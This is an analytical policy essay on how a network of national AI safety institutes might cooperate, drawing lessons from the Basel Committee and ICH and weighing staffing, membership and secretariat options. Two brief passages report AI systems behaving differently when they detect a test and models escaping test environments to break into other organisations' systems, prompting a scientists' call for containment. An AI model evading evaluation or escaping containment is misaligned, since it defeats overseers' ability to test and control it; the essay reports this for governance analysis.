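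The working group also restructured E6, putting the general principles in one document and the practical advice in annexes. Annex 2, on newer designs such as trials that patients can join from home, took longer than the rest, but the regulators did not have to hold back the principles until it was ready. ICH adopted the annex on 3 June 2026, and it takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*.

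### The 2015 reform and the World Health Organization

For 25 years ICH was an informal conference. In October 2015 its members turned it into an association under Swiss law, with an assembly of all members, and opened it to regulators from other regions. The six founders kept seats on the committee that manages its operations, along with the Canadian and Swiss regulators, according to the Graduate Institute (2019).

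ICH had 17 members in June 2020 and 25 in June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). Nigeria and South Africa joined in November 2025. To join, a regulator must already apply at least three core guidelines, including E6, as SBE News (2025) reported when Nigeria joined. Hong Kong had expected to need eight to ten years to qualify but did so in about three, according to *HK joins int'l drug standards body* (2026).

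WHO, which represents almost every country, is only a standing observer at the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), as is IFPMA, the international federation of pharmaceutical companies. IFPMA's *The International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* sets out a standing observer's rights, which include attending assembly and management meetings without a vote.

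WHO had published its own guidelines on good clinical practice in 1995, a year before ICH, according to *Clinical Research in Resource-Limited Settings*. ICH's version became more widely recognised, probably because the regulators behind it controlled access to the three largest markets for new medicines. Companies that wanted to sell in those markets had good reason to follow ICH's guideline wherever they ran trials.

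ICH's influence spread well before its membership did. *The Distributional Effects of Transnational Pharmaceutical Regulation* (Berman, 2012) describes how emerging and developing countries outside ICH adopted its guidelines. From 1999, a cooperation group included representatives of other regions, but they had no vote. At the World Health Assembly in 2014, India and China objected to references to ICH in a resolution on medicines regulation, according to Third World Resurgence, a magazine critical of ICH. China's regulator has since joined ICH.

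Critics have also questioned the content of the guidelines. The Access Campaign of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières saw a "creeping privatization" of international regulation. *Defining clinical trial quality from the perspective of resource-limited settings* argues that problems arose in poorer countries and in university research because regulators and companies from the Global North had mainly shaped E6.

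McMahon, Conway and colleagues (2009) went further in *The Unintended Consequences of Clinical Trials Regulations*, calling the effect on non-commercial trials in Europe disastrous. Their paper is advocacy, and part of their complaint is about European regulation, since they concede that the ICH guideline is not usually binding. But the paper shows how a guideline written for companies seeking approval can burden a university team comparing two old medicines.

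### Where the comparison with AI fails

| | Basel Committee | ICH | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the expertise | Bank supervisors and central banks | Medicines regulators and companies | Institutes and AI developers |
| Who gives political backing | Central bank governors, then also the G20 | Mainly the regulators' own governments | Members' governments and some summit leaders |
| Who takes the work to non-members | The Financial Stability Institute, the IMF and the World Bank | Regional groups, observers and companies | Mostly individual institutes |
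| What members can do at home | Require banks to hold capital | Keep a medicine off the market | Advise and test; only the EU AI Office enforces rules |
| How members get evidence | Banks must report to them | Companies must submit trial results | Mostly by agreement with developers |

Bank supervisors and medicines regulators set standards that are informal only at the international level, so their example doesn't show that informal cooperation is enough. A bank that falls below its national capital requirement may have to stop paying dividends, and a company with poor trial data may lose the right to sell a medicine. If the Network's ten members agreed tomorrow on a limit on AI models' hacking ability, nine of them could only ask companies to respect it.

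Many bank supervisors and medicines regulators already had legal powers when they began to align their work internationally, whereas AI safety institutes are trying to align their methods before most governments have decided whether to give anyone such powers. This gives the institutes more freedom to change a method that does not work, but leaves them with less to offer companies. A medicines company gains a great deal if three regulators accept one trial. An AI developer with no duty to submit a model anywhere gains little from a common test, unless it was already working with several institutes.

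The science of AI evaluation is also less mature than the science behind medicines regulation and, to a lesser extent, bank supervision. A clinical trial can show whether patients live longer, and regulators have decades of such results. Bank supervisors had data on loans and losses, yet many of the risk figures they accepted before 2008 turned out to be unreliable. Basel suggests that an official threshold can give false comfort even in an old industry with compulsory reporting. AI evaluators have a harder task because the system changes every few months and may behave differently when it detects a test.

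Both procedures are too slow to copy in full. E6(R3) took more than five and a half years from the choice of topic to adoption, compared with 20 months for the Network's first guidance.

### What the institutes can still use

Peer review needs no power over companies. Basel's reviewers compared national rules with an agreed text and published what they found. The Network's members could review each other against their July guidance in the same way, with two institutes checking a third's logs and perhaps repeating part of its test. Weak institutes would learn from the review, and outsiders would have more reason to trust the strong ones. The reviewers would need access to the test records, so they should begin with models that anyone can download.

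The limit on banks' own models also suggests a way to make tests comparable. Each evaluator could report one run with the same fixed, simple settings alongside its own best attempt, so readers could see how much of a score came from the model and how much from the evaluator's effort. Unlike the capital floor, this common run would not guarantee a minimum level of safety, and it would need regular updates as models change.

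Experts and senior officials settled the substance of Basel III before leaders endorsed it, which is a better way to secure political backing than working to a summit deadline. Britain's plan for the G20 would be sounder if leaders endorsed methods that the institutes had already tried. The Network also has no equivalent of the governors' group, whose members understood the technical work and could commit their institutions. Without one, a minister with little technical knowledge may have to settle a dispute between testers, or the testers may have to settle a political question.

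ICH's rule on who signs the final text suits the Network. Developers have information about their models that institutes need, so excluding them from drafting would make the guidance worse. But only public bodies should approve it, and they should publish the developers' comments. These steps would make it easier to see the influence that developers have through their control of access to their models, but would not remove it.

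ICH's separation of principles from annexes would also help guidance keep up with AI. Evaluators could keep a short set of principles for years while replacing the annex on agents as often as necessary. Each annex should state which tests it covers. Otherwise, a hospital that wants to check a booking assistant may follow a procedure meant for measuring whether a frontier model can help build a weapon.

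Both networks waited too long to admit countries that were already using their standards. The Network can avoid this by inviting outside governments to join its working groups before it finishes its next guidance, and by training their staff as the Financial Stability Institute trains supervisors. ICH requires a regulator to apply some core guidelines before joining, which is fairer than choosing members by wealth or political closeness. But a similar test for the Network would shut out countries without computing power or access to models, so the Network would have to let them qualify through work they can do, such as writing and checking tests in their own languages.

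## Limited expertise: staff time and the choice of members

The same small staffs would advise the OECD, draft for ISO and brief the UN panel, which would leave them less time for testing. The shortage also affects membership, since a country with no evaluators needs help, at least at first, from countries that have them.

### Staff and budgets

According to CSIS, the more established institutes each employed about 20 to 30 people in late 2024, most of them technical experts. Budgets were around $10 million a year, though Britain's was more than six times as large. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a survey from about September 2024 by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives more detail on funding.

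| Member | Staff | Money | Date or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical established institute | 20 to 30 | About $10 million a year | Late 2024 |
| United Kingdom | – | About £50 million ($65 million) a year, after an initial investment of £100 million | 2024, with yearly funding promised until 2030 |
| United States | – | $10 million; the government had requested $47.7 million more for the institute and related AI work | 2024/25 |
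| European Union | About 50 expected in the AI Office's safety unit | €46.5 million to set up the whole AI Office | 2024 |
| Canada | – | C$50 million (about US$36 million) | 2024 to 2029 |
| Singapore | – | S$50 million (about US$37 million) to set up the research centre that became the institute | 2022 |

These amounts are hard to compare because some are yearly budgets and others are grants for starting an office. Spread over five years, Canada's funding comes to about US$7 million a year, less than the typical budget. The Centre for Future Generations found the funding of the Japanese and French members unclear.

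French staff are also hard to count because INESIA, the French institute, brings together four existing bodies, and the total depends on how many of their employees one includes. The four include the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the metrology laboratory LNE. According to LNE (2025), the laboratory had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems before INESIA opened.

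These figures are all about two years old or older. Since then the American institute has changed its name twice and the British one has moved to the prime minister's office, so the table is a better guide to proportions than to current staffing.

An institute can have a large budget and still be slow to hire experts. The Centre for Future Generations reports that after 81 days Britain's institute had hired people with more than 50 years' combined technical experience at frontier AI laboratories. The EU AI Office had €46.5 million, but after more than 100 days it lacked a chief scientist and a head for its safety unit. Some developers told the Centre that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that an institute that keeps sending its best testers to meetings could lose testing time and eventually access to models.

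### Testers and officials

CSIS warned about demands on a small community of government experts but did not distinguish evaluators from officials. Evaluators run the tests, while officials follow negotiations, know what their government will accept and can suggest new wording overnight. A government can usually find another official more easily than another evaluator.

Officials outside the institutes already do some of the Network's work. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) noted that the US State and Commerce Departments were helping to prepare the first meeting, while the British and American institutes did most of what a secretariat would do.

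But officials can miss a technical problem. Suppose a draft G20 text calls for every advanced model to pass an independent safety test. A diplomat may find this harmless, but an evaluator would ask which test, how hard the tester should try to get the model's best performance, and what score counts as a pass. An evaluator could raise these points after an hour with the draft, without joining the delegation. An ISO working group takes much more of an evaluator's time because its members write the testing method themselves.

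### The cost of a seat at every body

Suppose, using illustrative figures throughout, that the Network's ten members each employ 25 people, or 250 in all, and want to follow five bodies: the G7, the OECD with GPAI, the UN, ISO and the G20. If each institute assigns half a full-time post to each body, it uses 2.5 posts, and the Network as a whole uses 25, a tenth of its staff.

The effect on testing depends on who fills those posts. If an institute has 20 evaluators and five policy staff, 2.5 posts would take up an eighth of the evaluators' time or half of the policy staff's.

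The members could instead appoint one institute as lead member for each body, to deal with it on behalf of the whole Network. If each body needed one full post, this would take five posts, or 2% of the staff. But the other nine institutes would still need to read drafts, send comments and settle disagreements before the lead member could speak for them.

| Arrangement | Posts | Share of 250 staff |
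|---|---|---|
| Every institute gives half a post to every body | 25 | 10% |
| One lead member per body, with no coordination | 5 | 2% |
| The same, with the other nine each spending a day a month on each body | About 7 | 3% |
| The same, with the other nine each spending a day a week on each body | 14 | 6% |

If the other institutes each spent a day a week coordinating on each body, the saving would fall from 20 posts to 11. Using lead members would take more staff time than separate representation only if the other institutes spent more than two days a week on each body. The figure of 25 posts is a little high because it includes half-posts at the G7 for Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, which are not members. Without those, the total is 23.

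The burden might also fall unevenly. An institute with 25 staff would give up 4% of them to lead on one body and 20% to lead on all five. CSIS suggested in 2024 that the more mature institutes, such as the American, British and Singaporean ones, could take on greater responsibilities. That makes sense for a single project, but it could overstretch the institutes that joint testing depends on most.

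A count of posts also doesn't show what members lose when others speak for them. If an evaluator in Nairobi sends a comment to ISO through a colleague in London, she doesn't hear the objections and can't answer them. Even with no bad intent, the colleague may drop a point that matters to Kenya to win one that matters to Britain.

Governments have also given their institutes different mandates. INESIA is meant to support the regulator in applying the EU AI Act, and its work extends beyond generative and advanced systems, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*. The American institute has orders to resist burdensome foreign regulation, so a lead member could not represent both on whether the law should require a test. On such questions, each government would still have to send its own representative.

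### Choosing meetings by the decision at stake

In 2026 INESIA published *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?*, a paper on shortages of time, computing power, access to models and expertise. According to AISI's summary, evaluators should first ask which decision a test will inform, then begin with light testing to see quickly whether there is anything to examine in more depth, and state the limitations of their work when they report it.

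INESIA wrote this for choosing tests, but institutes could choose meetings the same way. A working group of experts decides what Part 8 of ISO's series on testing AI will require evaluators to document. A tester who can show the group two sets of logs and explain why the scores differ might change the text, so this meeting is worth an evaluator's time.

At the UN Dialogue in May 2027, governments will decide which priorities they can describe as common understandings. They will argue mostly about interests and money, and test results are unlikely to change their positions. An evaluator at the meeting could still stop them from promising something no test can verify, but a short written briefing for the diplomats would probably be enough to do that.

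The OECD released version 2.0 of its reporting form for the Hiroshima code in May 2026, so a permanent seat would have little effect until the next revision. An institute could spend a few days on the testing questions at that point, and otherwise wait until the OECD asked for help with a particular incident.

The advice to start with light testing also applies to meetings. An institute could first answer one written query or join one call, then commit a half-time post only if its comments had changed something. After a year, it could ask which passages in the resulting documents had changed because its tester took part. If nobody could name one, an official could take the tester's place.

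This way of choosing favours meetings where a decision is near, but people often learn that a decision is coming by attending earlier meetings. The Network itself grew out of a summit statement that set no goals. Officials could cover meetings where no decision is near and call in an evaluator when a technical question comes up. Institutes also can't always choose. AISI could hardly have refused the prime minister's G20 deadline because it failed the French test.

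### Breadth and the ability to contribute

CSIS recommended in 2024 that the Network be open to more countries that want to join. AI risks cross borders, a larger group could extend agreement on testing to more countries, and developing countries might notice dangers that the existing members had missed. But a larger group might also act more slowly and find it harder to agree. Even a country with similar values may have so little expertise that working with it takes more effort than its contribution is worth.

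To manage this trade-off, CSIS suggested that candidates show a minimum level of expertise and capacity before joining, and that each member's influence grow with the time, money and skill it contributes. This would reward investment, but it would give the least say to members that can't contribute more, even if they know a lot about how people use AI in their countries.

The 2024 proposal by Adan and colleagues was to create three levels of participation:

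- **Core members** would have an established institute or an equivalent national body, full voting rights and access to everything the Network shares. They would need strong cybersecurity.
- **Associate members** would be countries whose work on AI safety is still new. They could join working groups and use some shared resources, but not vote.
- **Observers** could include other governments, international organisations, universities and companies. They would give expert advice to particular groups.

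The levels exist because some information is riskier to share. Adan and colleagues advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models, and preferred to leave such arrangements to individual institutes. Not every country would need its own institute, because neighbouring countries could share one, much as Germany and Italy take part through the EU.

Growth would also increase the staff time needed to deal with other bodies. If the Network doubled to 20 members and each still gave half a post to each of the five bodies, the total would rise from 25 posts to 50. If one lead member gave a full post to each body and every other member gave a day a week per body, the total would be 24. Twenty members could therefore cooperate through lead members with about as much staff time as ten would need to represent themselves separately, though agreeing a common position among 20 would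 probably take longer than a day a week.

The Network has not grown so far. The US government called the first ten countries and blocs the "initial" members, which implied that others would follow. But AISI listed the same ten members after the Seoul meeting in July 2026, with no associates or observers.

### Kenya's membership

In late 2024 Kenya would have failed most tests of capacity, because its government had not yet said whether it would set up an institute. Under the three-level proposal it could have been an associate at most. It still became a full member, and it now has an institute. According to the 2026 study by Adan and colleagues, Kenya was one of only two members outside the leading institutes to contribute new tasks to the joint agent test, and its tasks dealt with fraud. If the Network had required proven expertise in advance, it would have lost this work.

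The same study shows the limits of Kenya's position. Kenya was one of four members outside the leading institutes that contributed substantially to the design of the agent test, but the only one of the four with no record of running a model. The leading institutes scored the answers to Kenya's tasks with their own tools and set the framework for the analysis. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no public record shows that it has its own computing equipment.

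Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap". A country may supply languages, tasks and labour while others decide which harms count, how to score them and whether to repeat the test. More resources would not close this gap if others still made those decisions.

National income does not fully explain who ran the models. Canada, a rich country, has no documented model runs in any of the three joint tests either. Its staff translated, checked and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi, a role close to Kenya's. The published records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. Canada may have preferred to use its evaluators elsewhere.

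### The charge that the Network is a club of rich states

The Network's members are mostly high-income, and the richest do most of the testing. This matters for the quality of the results as well as for fairness. In the agent test, the automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no Indian institution belongs to the Network. In the 2024 pilot, members reported results in Swahili and Yoruba, with no recorded African participation in the analysis. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of work caused the errors, but the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the tools.

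The usual responses to limited expertise are training, shared tools and partnerships. The Network already offers written guidance, and some members publish free testing software. These are useful to a team that has computers and access to models, but a team that lacks either still needs money to pay for it.

An evaluation need not require much computing power or outside funding. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects, including one by Sunbird AI in Uganda that used about 20 GPU-hours, or one specialised chip running for 20 hours. A team from two South African universities used its own equipment and rented some more, without outside funding. These were the only two projects in which African teams controlled both the design and the resources, and the only two that the researchers rated highly independent. Projects that African teams designed but ran on someone else's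 computing power were rated partially independent at most. The researchers admit that this result follows partly from how they defined independence, and that they had few cases.

A shortage of equipment is often not the main problem. In a study led from Barcelona, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans of unborn babies, and the analysis ran on a single consumer graphics card, but African institutions did not design the evaluation or carry out the analysis. They needed people with the right skills and the authority to lead, which donated hardware would not have provided.

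Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test should have direct access to the models, lead at least one part and be free to publish. The Network could try this in its next agent exercise by having Kenya's institute lead the fraud tasks. The institute could run them on models that anyone can download, with richer members paying for the computing power. It would not need secret information about unreleased models, and the other institutes could check the results.

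Training takes time from the same scarce evaluators. Two full-time trainers would take as much of the Network's staff time as four half-time seats at outside bodies. Training would often be a better use of those two posts, because a trained evaluator can add to the Network's capacity for years, while someone has to fill a seat every year. The benefit depends on trained evaluators staying, and a young institute may lose its best one to a company soon after the course ends.

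In 2024, Adan and colleagues proposed a joint fund to help poorer members take part in working groups. Contributions could be voluntary at first and later depend on factors such as national income. Charities and companies might pay for particular projects, but the Network would then need strict disclosure rules. Money from AI developers would be especially awkward because the Network tests their products.

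CSIS proposed partnership programmes with GPAI, the OECD or the G20 to reach interested countries that lack the expertise to join. The OECD's partnership with GPAI already includes 44 governments, so the Network could offer them a yearly course without running its own outreach programme. This would address the complaint about access to knowledge, but countries that only took the course would have no more say over which risks the Network tests for or which languages it tests in.

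### India, China and a rival organisation

India hosted the 2026 summit and has hundreds of millions of people who speak languages in which the Network's automatic judges performed poorly. It also nominated a representative to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as did China, Kenya and more than two dozen other countries and organisations. A wide membership is easier for the panel than for the Network because panel members only give technical feedback on a public document and do not need to share confidential tests.

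A working group on tests in Hindi and Telugu would be a practical way to involve Indian evaluators before membership was settled. They could check whether translated tasks still make sense and find an automatic judge's errors. If the work went badly, their involvement would end with the project.

China is a harder case. In 2024 it had no official national institute like those in the Network, but several Chinese institutions did similar work. The main examples that Adan and colleagues named were:

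- the Shanghai AI Lab, which built the widely used testing platform OpenCompass and a safety benchmark that includes help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons;
- the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, a think tank within the industry ministry that evaluates AI through its Fangsheng platform;
- an institute at Tsinghua University that studies international AI governance and whose leaders have voiced concern about extreme risks.

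Adan and colleagues considered making China an associate member, or admitting particular institutions or scientists as observers. The US government would find a university researcher easier to accept than an office inside a Chinese ministry. A short project, such as one on the definition of an AI incident, would also be unlikely to reveal dangerous methods. But the American institute's task of tracking competition with China makes even a limited formal role unlikely for now.

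Meanwhile, China has created its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (2026). WAICO is supposed to coordinate AI standards, safety and access, and President Xi Jinping promised developing countries thousands of training places.

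WAICO may be as short of evaluators as the Network, with many more members to serve, since gaining signatories does not give it evaluators. But it offers training, which matches what governments put first in their comments before the UN Dialogue in Geneva. If developing countries learn to test AI through WAICO, they may adopt methods that the Network did not help write. The Rio Times warns that an audit accepted in one bloc might then not count in the other. Brazil is keeping its options open, since it is also preparing an AI law close to the EU's. The Network could therefore still invite Brazilian evaluators into a working group, perhaps on tests in Portuguese.

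## Options for engagement, from separation to merger

The Network's members can't send evaluators to every meeting, but they also can't ignore the bodies that may decide how governments use their tests. They have six main options:

1. Stay separate. The members test models and write guidance for one another, and leave the G7, the OECD, the UN and ISO to their governments. This needs no new agreement, though someone still has to read what the other bodies produce to avoid repeating it.
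2. Publish work for others to adopt. All ten members approve a text and release it free of charge, with permission to reuse it, a version number and a contact who answers questions. They also have to keep it up to date. No other body has to consent.
3. Advise as an observer or liaison. The Network or a single institute sends someone who can speak at another body's meetings but not vote. The other body has to agree, and anyone who speaks for the whole Network needs a position that all ten members share. To join an ISO working group, the Network would also have to win a vote among national standards bodies.
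4. Assign a lead member to each body. One institute deals with the OECD for all ten, another with ISO, and so on. The members have to write a mandate that states what the lead member may say without asking, how long the others have to comment, and what happens if they disagree.
5. Place the secretariat in an existing organisation. The Network keeps its own members and agenda, but an organisation such as the OECD employs the people who arrange its meetings and keep its records. This takes a contract with the host, a budget, and rules on which documents the host's staff and member governments may see.
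6. Merge into a larger body. The Network's joint work becomes a programme of the OECD, the UN or a new agency, whose members then set the agenda. Governments on both sides have to agree, and a new agency with legal powers would need a treaty. The ten national institutes would still exist.

Publishing can be combined with any of the other options. Advising can also be combined with lead members, since they are one way to organise advice. A hosted secretariat could take over the lead members' paperwork but not their technical work. Separation rules out advising. After a merger, the Network would not need lead members or its own secretariat.

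### Where the main proposals stand

CSIS advised the network to avoid duplication and supply expertise. This rules out strict separation but leaves open whether the network should publish, advise or appoint lead members. CSIS also recommended that the members meet regularly, perhaps every six months. Other bodies won't wait that long for comments on a draft, so someone would need authority to speak for the members between meetings.

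In 2024, Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed that the Network offer other forums technical skill and speed in exchange for some of their legitimacy and breadth. They also suggested that representatives of those forums could observe the Network's work. This would save evaluators from attending more meetings, but the observers would need enough technical knowledge to follow discussions of test methods.

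The Future Society's guest article for the OECD recommends that the Network engage with the UN selectively, so that the Network keeps its independence and technical focus. The article also advises the UN to balance the Network's contributions with those of other states, because countries without institutes could otherwise lose influence. The same concern applies to any option where the Network advises a body with a wider membership.

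Kerry and colleagues, in a study for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, oppose consolidation as premature. They expect a larger, more centralised structure to get caught up in bureaucracy and geopolitical tension. Their main precedent is the internet, which has no central governing body. A non-profit corporation, ICANN, manages its names and numbers, and engineers and companies agree on most of the technical rules. Kerry and colleagues concede that AI raises far more public policy questions than internet addresses do, and that the internet's loose design later required security and privacy fixes. Their argument counts against a merger but not against lead members or a hosted secretariat.

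Microsoft funded the CSIS paper, and Microsoft and Meta donate to Brookings. Brookings states that donations do not influence its findings, and the arguments can be judged on their merits, but both companies have a commercial interest in the case against centralisation because a central body could subject them to stricter rules.

### Calls for a new central body

Other people want an organisation with more authority than any existing one. Guterres and three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, have called for one similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

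A group of scientists proposed a more gradual approach in September 2024. According to Fortune (2024), they wanted countries to create national authorities that would respond to AI incidents and cooperate with each other. A new international body would follow in the long term.

A year later more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on "red lines" that AI must not cross, to be in operation with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out that the signatories did not say what the lines should be. It also expected American opposition to prevent much progress. The British compact proposed for the G20, which leaders would not sign until November 2027, is later and weaker than what the signatories asked for.

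The scientists' open letter of 13 October 2026 has a narrower purpose. Its 463 signatories were responding to cases in which AI models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* gives their three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment immediately. At first they should keep such models air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks.
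- An international body should standardise safe ways to give these models more access, for example to the internet, and should keep a record of containment failures.
- Organisations should have to report security incidents that involve such failures to this body, and the reports should eventually become public.

None of this requires existing institutes to merge, and the proposed body would not license models or decide which ones a company may build. But the signatories consider companies' voluntary commitments inadequate, so they want more than another source of advice.

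Two objections came from people who see no need for the body. According to one report, Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with two of the signatories, did not sign the letter and attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said a few days before the letter that the EU AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

The signatories partly agree with LeCun. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them calling some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". If companies can prevent many escapes by following existing rules, enforcing those rules is more important than writing new standards. Virkkunen's answer also has a limit, since the Act can't compel a developer that sells nothing in Europe to report an escape.

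The register of incidents is the stronger part of the proposal. The OECD's monitor relies on news reports, so it misses incidents that companies don't disclose. An international body could not force companies to report them unless governments passed laws requiring it. National registers that share their records would therefore be easier to create, and would follow the order scientists proposed in 2024. The US task force's demand for incident reports, made days before the letter, is a step towards a national register.

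Whoever runs a containment body would need people who can test whether a capable agent can escape. Most people with that skill work for AI developers or the Network's institutes. The body would either compete with the Network for staff or ask it for help, so the choice among the six options would remain.

### Three ways to run a secretariat

The Future Society's article sets out three models for a secretariat, with benefits and drawbacks, and does not choose between them.

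| Model | Main benefits | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating among members, as in the G7 | Members share the work and the influence | Priorities shift, and experience gets lost at each handover |
| Fixed in one country | Continuity, with established offices and contacts | Other members may suspect bias |
| Hosted by an international organisation such as the OECD or UN | Wider credibility, legal protection and a way to share costs | Slow procedures, less attention to frontier AI, and harder cooperation with developers |

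Simply rotating the secretariat among members would suit the Network badly. With yearly turns, each of the ten members would run it once a decade. The first joint guidance took 20 months, so at least one handover would have happened during the work. An institute with 25 staff would have to commit 8% of them for the year if it assigned two people to the job. CSIS also warned that rotating leadership can be ineffective and favour the interests of whichever member leads. The Network could avoid some of these problems by rotating its chair while keeping the same secretariat staff.

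Britain's role as coordinator comes closest to a secretariat fixed in one country. There is a practical case for Britain because its institute had more secure funding than the American one, which depended on yearly decisions in Congress, when the Centre for Future Generations compared them in 2024. But Britain is promoting its own AI principles in the G20, so other members could reasonably ask whether a secretariat in London would serve Britain's agenda.

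The Future Society offers the World Bank as an example of the fixed model, but the comparison is weak. Although the Bank is based in Washington, it is an international organisation with its own staff and many member governments. If British civil servants ran the Network, they would answer to British ministers.

A host such as the OECD could provide the Network with staff who don't answer to any single member. However, Kenya and Singapore do not belong to the OECD, so they would have no vote on its budget or management. All the Network's countries belong to the UN, but the American government has opposed a UN AI body whose work is much less sensitive than the Network's.

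An organization that hosts another may also gradually take it over, as the OECD did with GPAI. But the BIS has hosted the secretariat of the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, for decades, and the Committee still sets its own standards. The Network's hosting contract could guard against a takeover by reserving decisions on members, subjects and publications for the ten institutes.

Developers may be less willing to share models if an outside organisation handles the confidential test results. The simplest protection is to keep those results away from the secretariat. Its staff could still arrange meetings, circulate drafts and keep a list of emergency contacts.

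In 2024, Adan and colleagues proposed a secretariat with permanent places for the British and American institutes and rotating places for one to three other members. Its staff would help members cooperate without becoming a centre of power. This would have given the Network some continuity, but it would also have tied the secretariat to American politics. Given its orders on foreign regulation, the American institute would now be an awkward permanent point of contact for the EU or the UN. A small, jointly paid staff with no permanent places for any government would avoid that problem.

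### What the theories predict

Research on international institutions helps explain why sensible people disagree about these options. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other fields, such as trade, to compare a central institution with a fragmented set of smaller ones.

A central institution can have more political weight, and it spares governments the work of following many separate forums. But it may be slow to act and hard to change once its rules no longer fit the technology. It also has to trade strict rules against wide membership, because strict rules discourage countries from joining. Cihon and colleagues conclude that much depends on how the institution is designed. For now, they recommend monitoring existing efforts to see whether these organise themselves or prove insufficient.

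Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a group of overlapping institutions with no single head. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004, in a study of the rules on plant genetic resources. When one institution is deadlocked, governments can continue cooperating in another. But a government can also choose the institution with the weakest rules, or promote a new rule that contradicts one it dislikes.

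A third line of research looks at how officials work with their foreign counterparts. Anne-Marie Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004) describes regulators, judges and legislators dealing with each other directly, often without a treaty. They exchange information, help each other enforce rules and copy methods that work. On this view, a group like the Network gains trust through repeated practical work, and its methods spread because other officials find them useful. Critics worry that such groups answer to nobody outside their own profession and leave out countries with few specialists.

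Slaughter's account suggests that technical staff will keep working together when governments quarrel. Research on regime complexes gives more weight to governments, which will use whichever channel serves their interests. Events in 2026 partly support both theories. In July the ten members, including the United States, agreed on guidance based on an American document. Two months later the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from British testers. Professional ties had helped the members agree on a method but did not protect access to the models.

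Small countries are another point of conflict. The case for centralisation implies that they do better with one forum, because they can't afford to attend five, whereas regime-complex theory suggests that several forums give them more chances to be heard. Attendance supports the case for one forum, since 163 countries came to the UN Dialogue and only nine belong to the Network in their own right. But Kenya wrote fraud tasks that the Network's members ran, and a speech in Geneva probably could not have affected a test as directly. A small country may therefore need the UN to influence priorities and a technical group to influence methods.

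Kerry and colleagues expect separate efforts to build on each other, the kind of self-organisation Cihon and colleagues wanted to monitor. AI testing shows some signs of this, such as the Network's use of NIST's guidance and the OECD's question about institutes. But ISO is drafting documents on red teaming with no formal link to the Network. One official could do most of the monitoring by listing the main new texts on evaluation once a year and checking where they repeat or contradict each other.

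All three approaches mostly describe relations between governments, but private companies hold the AI systems that institutes need to test. A body could have wide membership, good rules and trusted officials, and still lack evidence because developers refused to share their models with it.

### Comparing the six options

The ratings in this table are judgements of each option relative to the others. A "good" rating for expert time means evaluators can spend most of their time on testing. Resilience is how well an option would survive if a member government changed its policy.

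| Option | Expert time | Speed | Confidentiality | Legitimacy | Uptake | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay separate | Good | Good | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Publish | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Advise | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Fair |
| Lead members | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Hosted secretariat | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |
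| Merge | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair | Fair |

**Expert time.** Separation requires no outside meetings, and publishing adds only some editing to work that evaluators already do. Advising rates poorly because it takes the most time if every institute sends someone to every body, though one institute attending one useful meeting spends very little time. Using lead members reduces the time needed, but the other nine still have to read drafts and comment. A hosted secretariat would mainly save officials' time, since its staff could not run tests. After a merger, the same evaluators would have to serve many more governments.

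**Speed.** Institutes that work separately can act as soon as they agree among themselves. Publishing in the Network's name is slower because all ten have to approve the wording. Advisers depend on the other body's timetable, which can mean two months for a UN panel brief or three years for an ISO standard. Lead members face the same timetable and also have to consult their colleagues, though they can reply on the spot to points their mandate covers. A hosted secretariat could keep work moving between meetings, but the host's procedures may cancel the gain. A merger would be slowest, because governments would have to negotiate it first and then make more decisions together.

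**Confidentiality.** In a separate Network, each institute controls what leaves its own systems. The same is true if the Network publishes its work, as long as someone checks the text for dangerous details. An adviser who knows confidential results may reveal something when answering a question. A lead member needs to know more about other institutes' work to represent them, so more information circulates. With a hosted secretariat, the risk depends on whether the staff can see test results. A merger rates poorly because developers agreed to share their models with particular institutes, but the other governments would expect to see what they were paying for.

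**Legitimacy.** The network's ten mostly rich members have little claim to decide for others, and staying separate would not change that. Publishing their work lets outsiders criticise it but gives them no vote. Advising a wider body does well on legitimacy because that body makes the decision. Relying on lead members is less convincing, since other countries may see a British or American representative as speaking for a government. A host organisation would add some credibility, but the same ten members would still decide. A merger would give many more countries a say.

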